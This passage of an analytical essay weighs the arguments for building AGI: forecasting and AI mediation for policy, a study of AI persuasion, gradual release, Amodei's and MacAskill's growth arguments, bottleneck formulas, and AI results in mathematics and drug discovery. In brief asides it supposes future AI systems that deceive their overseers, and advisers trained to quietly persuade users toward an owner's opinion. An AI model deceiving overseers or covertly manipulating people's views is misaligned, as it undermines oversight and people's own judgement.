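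Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. If cities tend to hire more police when crime is rising, a forecaster can correctly predict high crime in cities that hire, although the hiring reduces crime. A minister needs to know what effect a decision would have, but forecasts of that effect are harder to score because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The forecasting company Mantic has already worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, but hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers.

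### When interests conflict

The main objection to the idea that AGI would improve policy is that governments often know what would work and don't do it, because someone with influence would lose. The United States restricts sugar imports, which keeps the domestic price high. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2023 that this costs consumers $2.5–3.5 billion a year, or about $9 per person. Much of the gain goes to a few thousand farms. Hardly anyone writes to Congress about $9, but the growers can afford lobbyists. Neither side would learn anything new from a perfect forecast of what would happen without the restrictions.

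Still, better evidence or patient mediation has sometimes changed a decision. In the 1990s Mexico ran a randomized trial of paying poor families to keep their children in school, and found that the children stayed longer. When the opposition won the presidency in 2000, the new government kept and expanded the programme, although Mexican presidents had usually scrapped their predecessors' anti-poverty schemes.

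Mediation helped in deciding how to allocate donor kidneys, where interests conflict directly because each kidney can go to only one patient. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes how American doctors, patients and advocates replaced the old allocation rules with a formula that weighs ten variables. Doctors and patient groups both praised the result, but the process took 20 years. A machine that drafts proposals in seconds could shorten that process, though probably not the time people need to trust a formula that decides who gets an organ.

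Sometimes the people who gain from a policy change can pay those who lose. In 2004 the US Congress ended tobacco quotas by arranging about $10 billion in payments to growers and quota owners over ten years. An AI system that was good at finding such bargains would be useful even where everyone already knew the facts. It could do less where one side doesn't trust the other to pay, or where a new discovery gives someone a reason to break the deal.

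The objection is right about many policies, but not all. Knowledge seems to help most when the parties share a goal but disagree about how to reach it, and mediation seems to help most when some outcome is acceptable to all of them. Sugar policy currently meets neither condition, though a buyout could meet the second.

### Advisers that can also persuade

A system that can write a statement people on opposing sides will accept may also be able to persuade them of its owner's opinion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with people in almost 19,000 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved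 participants' ratings, compared with a chat about something else, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

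The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The full-speed AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the limited version made about 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making false ones.

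In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21p, compared with 7p for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The participants were also paid to take part in conversations lasting about 14 minutes, and few voters would talk to a stranger for that long without being paid.

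Ministers and officials, however, may consult an AI adviser every day, so fading matters less for them. The adviser can also produce claims faster than they can check them. Tessler's group looked for signs that its mediator pushed people towards one side and found none, but someone else could train a similar machine with a different aim.

In August 2026, a Hungarian government commissioner announced Közhang, a consultation platform. Frank (2026) reports in *Nemzeti konzultáció helyett az AI alakíthatja majd a közös álláspontot* that it is meant to turn people's opinions into common positions, possibly with AI's help. A private nonprofit will run it, so far without state money. Users of any such platform would find it hard to tell whether its common positions reflected views they already shared or views it had persuaded them to adopt.

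### Releasing systems step by step

Hackenburg's team could measure AI's persuasive power because companies had already made the models available. OpenAI has long used a broader version of this argument to justify releasing its systems gradually. In February 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a gradual transition to AGI would give the public, policymakers and institutions time to understand what was happening, experience the benefits and harms, and introduce regulation. He also hoped that learning from weaker systems would leave fewer problems that people have only one chance to solve.

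Events since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 partly support him. The European Commission's 2021 draft AI law had no specific rules for general-purpose models, but the law the EU adopted in 2024 has a chapter on them. In 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety and founded what is now the AI Security Institute. Experts had warned governments for years, but a product that officials could try themselves got more of their attention.

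The same release also sped up the competition. Google reportedly declared a "code red" within weeks and announced a rival chatbot in February 2023. Altman's post lists accelerating an unsafe race as a reason OpenAI might change its plans. If a release gives governments an extra year of warning but brings AGI a year closer, they have no more time to prepare than before, and nobody has a good estimate of either effect.

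Officials who learn to supervise weaker AI systems that cannot deceive them may also be poorly prepared for systems that can. In a fast takeoff, they might have no time to learn from systems of intermediate ability.

Companies could instead show new models to government testers without releasing them, which would put less pressure on rivals. But independent researchers would learn less, and ministers would have to defend new rules with evidence that voters could not examine.

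The argument for gradual release concerns how to build AGI rather than whether to build it, since governments need to learn what AGI can do only because someone is building it. The argument supports a company's decision to build AGI only if others would build it anyway, and would do so more suddenly or more secretly.

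## The case for adding cognitive capacity to global problems

The third reason for building AGI is the hope of ending disease, poverty and climate change. This hope is based on the assumption that these problems persist partly because people cannot bring enough cognitive capacity to them. Cognitive capacity is the amount and quality of thinking that people and machines together can apply to a problem.

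### From Ashby to Bostrom

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who studied the theory of machines, compared amplifying intelligence with amplifying muscle power in "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (1956). People gained mechanical strength from the steam engine rather than by breeding stronger workers. A little effort at the engine's controls directs a lot of power from the fuel. TIME's *Science* column explained his idea with a bulldozer, whose engine amplifies the driver's muscle power.

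Ashby treated solving a problem as selecting the right answer from many possibilities. A machine could generate possibilities, even at random, and keep those that met a standard set by a person. In one of his examples, someone asks for an economy with low unemployment, little violent crime and a minimum family income, without knowing how to achieve it. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* uses chess to show why such a machine can outdo its designer. A program that plays only the moves its programmer has marked as good can't play better than the programmer, but one that searches for moves and remembers what worked can.

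Ashby remarked that a long enough random sequence contains every answer, but it also contains far more nonsense. There are about 10⁸⁶ possible strings of 60 letters and spaces, so no machine could find a useful sentence by trying them all. Someone also has to test the candidate answers, which is quick for a chess move but can take years for an economic policy.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who later invented the computer mouse, wrote that population and output were growing but "the complexity of [mankind's] problems grows still faster". If so, people will fall behind unless their abilities improve. Engelbart did not measure complexity, and it is hard to see how anyone could. He proposed improving people's tools, language, methods and training together, starting with the people who build the tools, so that each improvement would speed up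 the next. His argument supports increasing cognitive capacity but not building AGI, because people would still do the thinking.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codes, made the strongest claim. He opened a 1965 article by saying that human survival depends on the early construction of an "ultraintelligent machine", which would far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He expected such a machine to design still better ones, so people would not need to invent anything else, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He gave little argument for the claim about survival. In a 1998 autobiographical note, he wrote that he suspected "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines.

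*Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a 2002 report commissioned by the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce, includes a prediction that understanding the brain will allow people to build a new kind of intelligent machine. Within half a century, such machines might create enough wealth to feed, clothe, house, educate and treat everyone on Earth. Turing had hoped that building a thinking machine would help explain thought, whereas in this passage the understanding comes first. The passage describes machines that would produce goods as well as answers, but leaves open who would own the machines and why the goods would reach the poor.

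In "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom found it hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not solve or help to solve. He named disease, poverty and environmental destruction, and said the benefits depended on giving the system benevolent goals. He also argued that the order in which dangerous technologies arrive matters. If people will probably build superintelligence eventually, they will have to face its risks anyway, and an early one could protect them from other dangers, such as nanotechnology weapons.

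This argument depends partly on how much hurrying would raise the risk from superintelligence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nanotechnology has a 5% chance of destroying humanity if people face it without superintelligence, and that superintelligence has a 10% chance whenever it comes. If nanotechnology comes first, the total risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is 10%. But if hurrying raises the risk from superintelligence to 15%, waiting would be safer.

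### Amodei's country of geniuses

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) gives the most detailed recent version of the argument. Amodei runs Anthropic and used to work in biology and neuroscience. He dislikes the term AGI and writes instead about "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could work alone for days or weeks and direct people, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Powerful AI is a higher bar than AGI, which only has to match people.

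Amodei rejects both the idea that such a system would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. He wants people to ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence helps with a particular task. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory may gain little from more ideas while it waits for cells to grow. He lists five things that can limit what intelligence achieves.

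| Limit | Amodei's examples |
| --- | --- |
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take a fixed time, and many have to follow one another |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them |
| Intrinsic complexity | Much better computers could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead |
| Constraints from humans | Rules on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments |
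| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum of energy |

He expects these limits to matter most at first. Later, AI might find ways around some of them, for instance by inventing a test on cells that replaces a test on animals.

His strongest claims are about biology, where he imagines AI doing everything a biologist does, including choosing and directing experiments. He thinks more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. One example is CRISPR, a gene-editing method adapted from a bacterial immune system. He believes such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers, for three reasons. The same few people often make several of them. Many could have come earlier, since biologists had known about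 CRISPR in bacteria for some 25 years before anyone repurposed it. And successful projects are often small and poorly funded, which suggests that ingenuity matters more than money.

Each of these facts has another possible explanation. A scientist who makes one big discovery attracts money and good students, who help with the next. The biologists who first noticed CRISPR sequences in the 1980s needed many more bacterial genomes to find out what the sequences were for, so part of the delay was a shortage of data. Amodei also mentions mRNA vaccines, where a clever idea already existed but the scientific community failed for years to support work on it.

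He infers from the tenfold rate that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, because even very clever researchers have to repeat some experiments and redesign some equipment. He is less worried about clinical trials. Many are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need a lot of patients to detect a benefit, whereas regulators approved the COVID vaccines within nine months. He expects the "compressed 21st century" to bring prevention or treatment for nearly all natural infectious diseases, a fall of 95% or more in cancer, and a human lifespan of about 150 years, though he admits that people might achieve that lifespan before anyone could know it.

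Amodei is less confident about poverty, because corruption, weak institutions and distrust of treatments would get in the way. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. His "dream scenario" is economic growth of 20% a year in the developing world, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 per person to China's present level in 5 to 10 years. Ten years at that rate would give about $12,400, close to China's level of about $13,000, but five years would give only $5,000. The region's population also grows by roughly 2.5% a year, which brings the ten-year figure below $10,000, so even at 20% growth the region would take longer to reach China's level than he says.

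Amodei expects AI to help with climate change by making clean energy and carbon removal cheaper, though he notes that technology isn't the only obstacle. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy or peace, since it also improves propaganda and surveillance. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later essay about the dangers of AI, starts from the same definition of powerful AI, so he fears the same ability he hopes will cure diseases.

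François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, has suggested that intelligence has diminishing returns. Asia Times quotes him comparing improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, where further gains are marginal once the ball is nearly spherical. He accepts that machines would have other advantages, such as speed. Amodei's case relies heavily on speed and on millions of copies, so it could hold even if no machine ever reasoned much better than the best scientists.

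### OpenAI's plan and Hassabis's hope

In June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist published a plan called *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), which NDTV reported under the title *Built to benefit everyone*. Its three goals for the company are to build an automated AI researcher, speed up the economy and give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI". Altman and Pachocki compare AI with the arrival of electricity in rural America, where appliances first saved labour and people later found many more uses for the power. Two months earlier, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) had predicted that what people can do with AI will dwarf what they could do with steam engines or electricity.

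The automated researcher resembles Engelbart's plan to help the tool-builders first. Altman and Pachocki think AI systems may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, and they say their researchers need this help to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The personal AGI would spread capacity over many smaller problems, such as understanding a medical bill or starting a business, and people would still decide what is worth doing. This is more democratic than a country of geniuses, but Altman and Pachocki don't explain how better advice for individuals would solve a problem like climate change, which requires people to act together.

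Demis Hassabis has long summarized DeepMind's mission as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. He looks for "root node" problems, whose solution opens up many other lines of research, and his usual example is predicting protein structures. He told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help to cure all disease, perhaps within a decade or so. Amodei's timeline begins only once powerful AI exists, so Hassabis's hope is bolder.

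### How more thinking becomes more ideas

Economists use an equation called the ideas production function to estimate how much progress extra research buys. One common form is

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is research effort, A is the level of technology that past ideas have produced, and α is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is usually below one, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.75, doubling the effort multiplies the flow of ideas by 2^0.75, or about 1.7. The exponent β (beta) is positive when researchers find the easy ideas first and have to work harder for the rest.

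*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, both taken from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. With these values, each doubling of technology cuts its growth rate to about a fifth of its previous level unless research effort rises roughly ninefold. This is broadly what happened between 1930 and 2020, when effective research effort grew about twentyfold, by the Bloom group's estimate, while the rate of progress stayed roughly constant.

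The equation gives some support to Engelbart's worry, since the number of thinkers has to keep growing just to maintain the pace of progress. It also means that adding many researchers at once would speed up progress only temporarily. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies this to AI research, treating efficiency gains as growth in the population of AI workers. A fixed number of these workers could not sustain exponential progress.

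MacAskill and Moorhouse think the number of AI workers could grow very quickly. They estimate that human research effort grows about 4% a year, while AI research effort grows at least 25-fold. They get the second figure by multiplying two trends. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and each year the same amount of computing power can run about ten times as many equally capable copies.

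They give two kinds of evidence for the tenfold gain, the first of which is price. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and by early 2025 a model that scored higher on a broad test of knowledge cost about $0.04. This 500-fold fall took between two and three years, so the price fell by a factor of roughly 8 to 22 per year. However, prices also reflect competition, and two models with similar scores on one test may differ a lot in how well they do research.

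The second is progress in training. More chips and better methods together increase "effective" training power more than tenfold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that doubling this power halves the cost of running a model of a given ability, but a calculation in their footnotes implies that halving the cost takes four times the training power. In that case, a tenfold increase makes models only about 3.2 times cheaper to run (the square root of 10), and AI effort grows about eightfold a year (3.2 × 2.5).

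The figure could also be higher, because MacAskill and Moorhouse leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, which could raise it to 75, and the chance that smarter models would achieve more than a larger number of models of the same ability. Their figure of 25 is a reasonable guess within a wide range. Their claim that AI effort is growing "600 times faster" than human effort is less helpful, because it comes from dividing 2,400% by 4%. At these rates, AI effort doubles about every two and a half months and human effort every 18 years, so AI effort doubles about 80 times faster.

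To see how much this growth would increase the flow of ideas, suppose AI research effort starts at 1% of human effort, human effort stays constant, and the stock of past ideas hardly changes. The 1% starting share and the exponent of 0.4 are illustrative, while the value of 0.75 comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse.

| Time and growth of AI effort | AI effort compared with human effort | Flow of ideas, exponent 0.4 | Flow of ideas, exponent 0.75 |
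| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| After 1 year, at 25 times a year | 0.25 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| After 2 years, at 25 times a year | 6.25 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| After 3 years, at 25 times a year | 156 | 7.5 | 44 |
| After 3 years, at 8 times a year | 5.1 | 2.1 | 3.9 |

In the fourth row, AI does 156 times as much research as all human researchers, since 0.01 × 25³ ≈ 156. Total effort, including the humans, rises from 1.01 to about 157, a factor of 156. With an exponent of 0.4, this multiplies the output of ideas by about 7.5 (156^0.4). An exponent of 0.75 gives about six times as many ideas from the same effort, so the exponent matters as much as the growth rate.

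An exponent of 0.4 is low for research effort as a whole, but perhaps not for thinking alone, because research also needs laboratories, materials and patients. If thinking accounts for about half of what goes into research and the rest stays fixed, the exponent on thinking falls from 0.75 to about 0.4. But some of the apparent duplication among human researchers may reflect less able people entering the field as it grows. Copies of an AI system would not become less able as their number grew, which is a reason to use a higher exponent for them.

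MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the growth would be large enough to overcome such obstacles. They calculate that if research effort rose about 600-fold over a decade, that decade would bring a hundred years of progress at the usual rate. In their conservative scenario, effort rises ten-million-fold after AI reaches parity with human researchers, which they say would bring more than 300 years of progress. Solving the equation with their values gives 280 to 300 years, slightly less than they report. They also try a more pessimistic model, in which each doubling of effort adds only a fixed amount to the flow of ideas. Ten million times the effort then yields about 13 times the flow, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

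They reply to the shortage of experiments by pointing out that researchers with abundant AI help could design better ones, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They also note that overall progress is an average across fields, so a slow field need not hold back the rest. This supports their claim about technology more than the case for AGI as a remedy for disease or poverty. By their own account, a century of progress in a decade could come from mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy research, with no progress in medicine.

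## Whether thinking is what global problems lack

A greater ability to think helps with a problem only where a shortage of thinking holds up the solution. Tuberculosis may not be such a problem. Doctors have had antibiotics that cure it since the 1950s, yet the World Health Organization estimates that it killed about 1.2 million people in 2024. Many of them never got a diagnosis or could not finish a treatment that usually lasts six months. Climate change has similar cases. The developers of SunZia, a power line that carries wind energy from New Mexico to Arizona, spent about 17 years getting permits, although engineers knew from the start how to build it.

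Critics of the third reason for building AGI say that work on many global problems is held up by experiments, materials, money, law or agreement, and that more thinkers wouldn't speed it up. But thinking could remove some of the delay. A one-week cure for tuberculosis, or a vaccine that reliably protected adults, would save many lives, and nobody knows how to make either.

### The speed-up limit

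A bottleneck is a step that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. Computer engineers have a formula for its effect, based on an argument that Gene Amdahl made in 1967 about computers with many processors. Suppose nobody can shorten a share s of a project's time, and AI does everything else k times faster. Then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

As k grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s. For example, a drug might take 12 years to develop, 7 of them in clinical trials and regulatory review. If AI did the other five years' work in six months, the drug would take 7.5 years. If AI did it instantly, the drug would still take 7 years, so the whole process could be at most 12/7 (about 1.7) times as fast.

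These durations are realistic. In 2010, Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published typical figures for the industry, including how many candidates pass each stage.

| Stage | Years | Candidates that pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding and refining a molecule | 4.5 | 51% |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 1 | 69% |
| Phase 1 trials, mainly for safety | 1.5 | 54% |
| Phase 2 trials, for first signs of benefit | 2.5 | 34% |
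| Phase 3 trials, on many patients | 2.5 | 70% |
| Review and launch | 1.5 | 91% |

The stages add up to 13.5 years, with 8 in trials and review, which again gives a limit of 1.7.

People who expect more from AI reply that better drug candidates would fail less often. On the Lilly figures, only about 12% of the drugs that enter trials reach patients (0.54 × 0.34 × 0.70 × 0.91). If AI doubled the phase 2 pass rate, that would rise to 23%, so the same number of candidates would yield twice as many drugs. The formula limits how soon one drug arrives, but not how many arrive each year. This is a good reply, though it offers little to someone already ill with a disease that has no treatment.

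A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients to show a benefit, and finding patients takes up much of a trial's time. Researchers can also redesign the trials. In March 2020 British hospitals began RECOVERY, a simple trial that assigned COVID patients to treatments at random as part of ordinary care. Within 100 days it showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. But this speed also depended on hospitals being full of suitable patients and on doctors knowing within 28 days who had survived. In a trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease, researchers have to wait years to see which healthy people become ill, unless they find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the disease.

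Joel Thayer, a policy adviser writing in Townhall in 2026, thinks the bottleneck in medical discovery may now be computation rather than ideas. He wants AI companies to help cure cancer before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. On the Lilly figures, a phase 3 trial takes longer than the time left, so any such cure would probably have to be in trials already.

### Mathematics

Extra thinking should help mathematicians more than almost anyone else, because they don't have to wait for cells to grow or permits to be approved. The results of autumn 2026 support this.

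On 8 September OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed in the equations can become infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the speed can become infinite. The agents worked for 88 hours, and NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the cost at $6–10 million at OpenAI's public prices.

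OpenAI also released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The code compiled, and mathematicians who spoke to NPR believe the result. But the proof relies on an outside force that pushes the fluid. The prize rules allow this, but the proof leaves open what happens without a force, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains. On 20 November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge claimed to have settled that case too, using AI, but they did not release a data file that others need to check a key step.

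In October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, covering 372 groups of results. It had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A day later the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and corrected 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist in London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one with a Lean proof. In late November about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the rest to be right or repairable, but he wants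 OpenAI to publish the model's failures as well. Without them, outsiders can't tell which kinds of problem it handles well.

The best-checked result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean code he had produced with an unreleased version of Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Experts had already vetted the Lean statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proves that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

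Machines have therefore helped to supply thinking that mathematicians had lacked for more than a century, although people still contributed. Alpöge chose the general approach before Claude "far outpaced" him, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, and he doesn't yet fully understand the parts Claude worked out. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told NPR that it had been very hard to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Buckmaster had hoped that insight into the equations would lead to better models of turbulence and of lift on aircraft. A proof that nobody can learn from doesn't provide those models, and engineers were already using the equations every day.

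Medicine depends less on understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it works. But they do need to know that a drug is safe and effective, and the only accepted way to find out is to give it to people and wait for the results. Medicine has no equivalent of Lean, software that could check a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day.

### Biology and medicine

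AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the clearest success in biology. In 2020 it entered CASP, a contest to predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, and the organizers regarded anything above 90 as comparable in accuracy to experimental results. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and in 2024 two of its scientists shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

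Tom Terwilliger and colleagues later compared AlphaFold's most confident predictions with experimental data. The errors were about twice as large as those in structures measured by experiment, and around 10% of these predictions had errors serious enough to mislead someone designing a drug. The researchers recommend treating the predictions as hypotheses, which reduce laboratory work but do not replace it. Knowing a protein's structure also helps mainly with the first stage in the Lilly table, so even perfect predictions would not shorten the trials.

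Some drugs that AI helped to find have now been through trials.

| Drug and disease | What the software did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zasocitinib, for psoriasis | Helped design a molecule for a target biologists already knew | Succeeded in two phase 3 trials, December 2025 |
| Rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs | Proposed both the target and the molecule | Promising phase 2 trial with 71 patients, June 2025 |
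| REC-994, for malformed blood vessels in the brain | Picked out an existing compound from images of cells | Dropped in May 2025, when longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit |
| BEN-2293, for eczema | Chose the target | Did no better than a placebo against itching and inflammation in phase 2, April 2023 |

Zasocitinib had the strongest results, and its owner, Takeda, said it would apply for approval. Whether the drug counts as an example of AI's work is debatable, because its designers relied heavily on physics simulations alongside machine learning. Rentosertib is a better test, since Insilico Medicine's AI chose the drug's target and designed the molecule. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 ml more air on average than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 ml less. But each of these groups had fewer than twenty patients, and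 the trial mainly tested safety.

A 2024 review by Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80–90% of molecules discovered with AI passed phase 1, well above the usual rate. About 40% passed phase 2, close to the industry's average, but that figure rests on only about ten molecules. These results would make sense if AI has become good at designing safe molecules but not at identifying which biological targets matter in a disease, which is mostly what phase 2 tests. If AI raised the phase 1 rate in the Lilly table from 54% to 85% and changed nothing else, about 18% of drugs entering trials would reach patients instead of 12%. That would be a valuable improvement, but most drugs would still fail.

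In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen disputes how much of the discovery was Claude's. According to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, the group says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, the discovery depended on years of laboratory work that thinking could not have replaced. Turning a discovery into a treatment also takes time. Britain approved the first medicine based on CRISPR in 2023, eleven years after researchers developed the method.

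### Software

Programmers need no trials or laboratories, but their work involves more than writing code. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang of how AI tools changed programmers' output. Coding activity rose by as much as 180%, while releases of finished software rose by 30% and downloads did not rise to match.

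The speed-up limit can produce a gap like this. If writing code is about 36% of the work of a release, doing it 2.8 times as fast makes the whole release about 1.3 times as fast, since 1/(0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.3. The rest of the work might be deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it. This is a rough illustration, because more activity doesn't always mean faster work, and some of the extra code may have been poor.

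The download figures suggest that users' limited time to try new programs is another bottleneck. But these figures don't count software that a company writes for itself, and a hospital's better scheduling program could help thousands of patients without anyone downloading it. AI tools are also improving quickly at reviewing and testing, so the share of work they can't speed up may fall.

### Harder ideas and weak links

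The main evidence that science needs ever more thinkers to keep up its pace comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues. They measured research productivity in various fields by dividing the rate of progress by the research effort behind it. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years. At that rate, keeping up the pace for another 30 years would take about five times as much research effort (2^(30/13)).

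Populations are growing more slowly and many are ageing, so people can't easily supply more research effort, and machines that do research would fill a gap. But Bloom and colleagues measured effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so their number of "researchers" also reflects spending on laboratories, equipment and materials. The figures therefore don't show how much of the extra spending AI could replace.

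In a 2011 paper on weak links, Jones tried to explain why some countries are so much richer than others. A textile factory needs raw materials, machines, electricity, healthy workers, transport, security and a licence. If the power fails every afternoon, better machines add little. Poor countries often have problems with several such inputs at once, so fixing one may not raise output much. His theory is therefore especially relevant to the hope that AGI will end poverty.

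A simple version of the idea treats thinking as one input and everything else as another. If thinking accounts for a share a of spending, and people get x times as much of it while the other inputs stay fixed, output rises by a factor of

1 / (a/x + (1 − a))

This is the speed-up limit again, with shares of spending in place of shares of time. It assumes that people can substitute one input for another, but not easily. If thinking accounts for half of spending, an unlimited supply of it only doubles output. An input that accounts for 2% of spending cannot raise output by much more than 2%, however abundant it becomes.

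Other inputs don't stay fixed for long, which weakens this calculation. Carmakers now run many crash tests on computers, saving steel and time. AI that controlled robots could also do physical work, leaving fewer tasks that have to wait for people. Jones and Christopher Tonetti allow for growing automation in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, and still estimate that the resulting acceleration in growth would make output only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060. They base these estimates on how automation has improved output in the past. If AGI took over tasks much faster than earlier machines did, the gains would come sooner.

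### How fast people adopt what AI offers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the pace at which people and organizations change will limit AI's effects. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and diffusion, the spread of those products through society. Factories, for example, took about forty years to gain much from electricity. At first owners replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor. Productivity rose only when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building and the work.

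New technology spreads most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Many American hospitals used a program that was supposed to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, outside researchers tested it at one hospital and found that it missed two thirds of cases. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to be careful, so they would still need evidence that a more capable system works before relying on it.

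Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that AI will spread slowly in hospitals, courts and power grids, where the law also makes it hard for new organizations to replace slow ones. Elsewhere AI is spreading faster than electricity did, because people already have the phones and computers it runs on. Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in half a year would be hard to explain if most firms were waiting to reorganize before using AI.

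A discovery can also spread more easily than the AI that made it. A clinic that never uses AI can still prescribe a drug that AI designed. Some inventions also help others spread faster. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, but the last natural case was in 1977. For much of that time, the vaccine spoiled quickly in hot countries. The eradication campaign succeeded partly because scientists had developed a freeze-dried vaccine that survived the heat and a two-pronged needle that let each batch vaccinate about four times as many people. The campaign also needed money, cooperation between rival governments and people willing to walk from village to village.

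### When a discovery leaves everyone worse off

The economists Kaushik Basu and Jörgen Weibull argue in "A knowledge curse" (2024) that new knowledge can do harm when people act in their own interest, whereas all the objections above treat it as useful but slow to take effect. Someone living alone could always ignore an unhelpful discovery, but two people may be unable to, because each has to worry about what the other will do with it.

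Suppose two countries fish the same sea with simple nets, and each earns 6. Scientists then invent a sonar system that finds every shoal. The table gives hypothetical earnings, with country A's first.

| | B keeps simple nets | B uses sonar |
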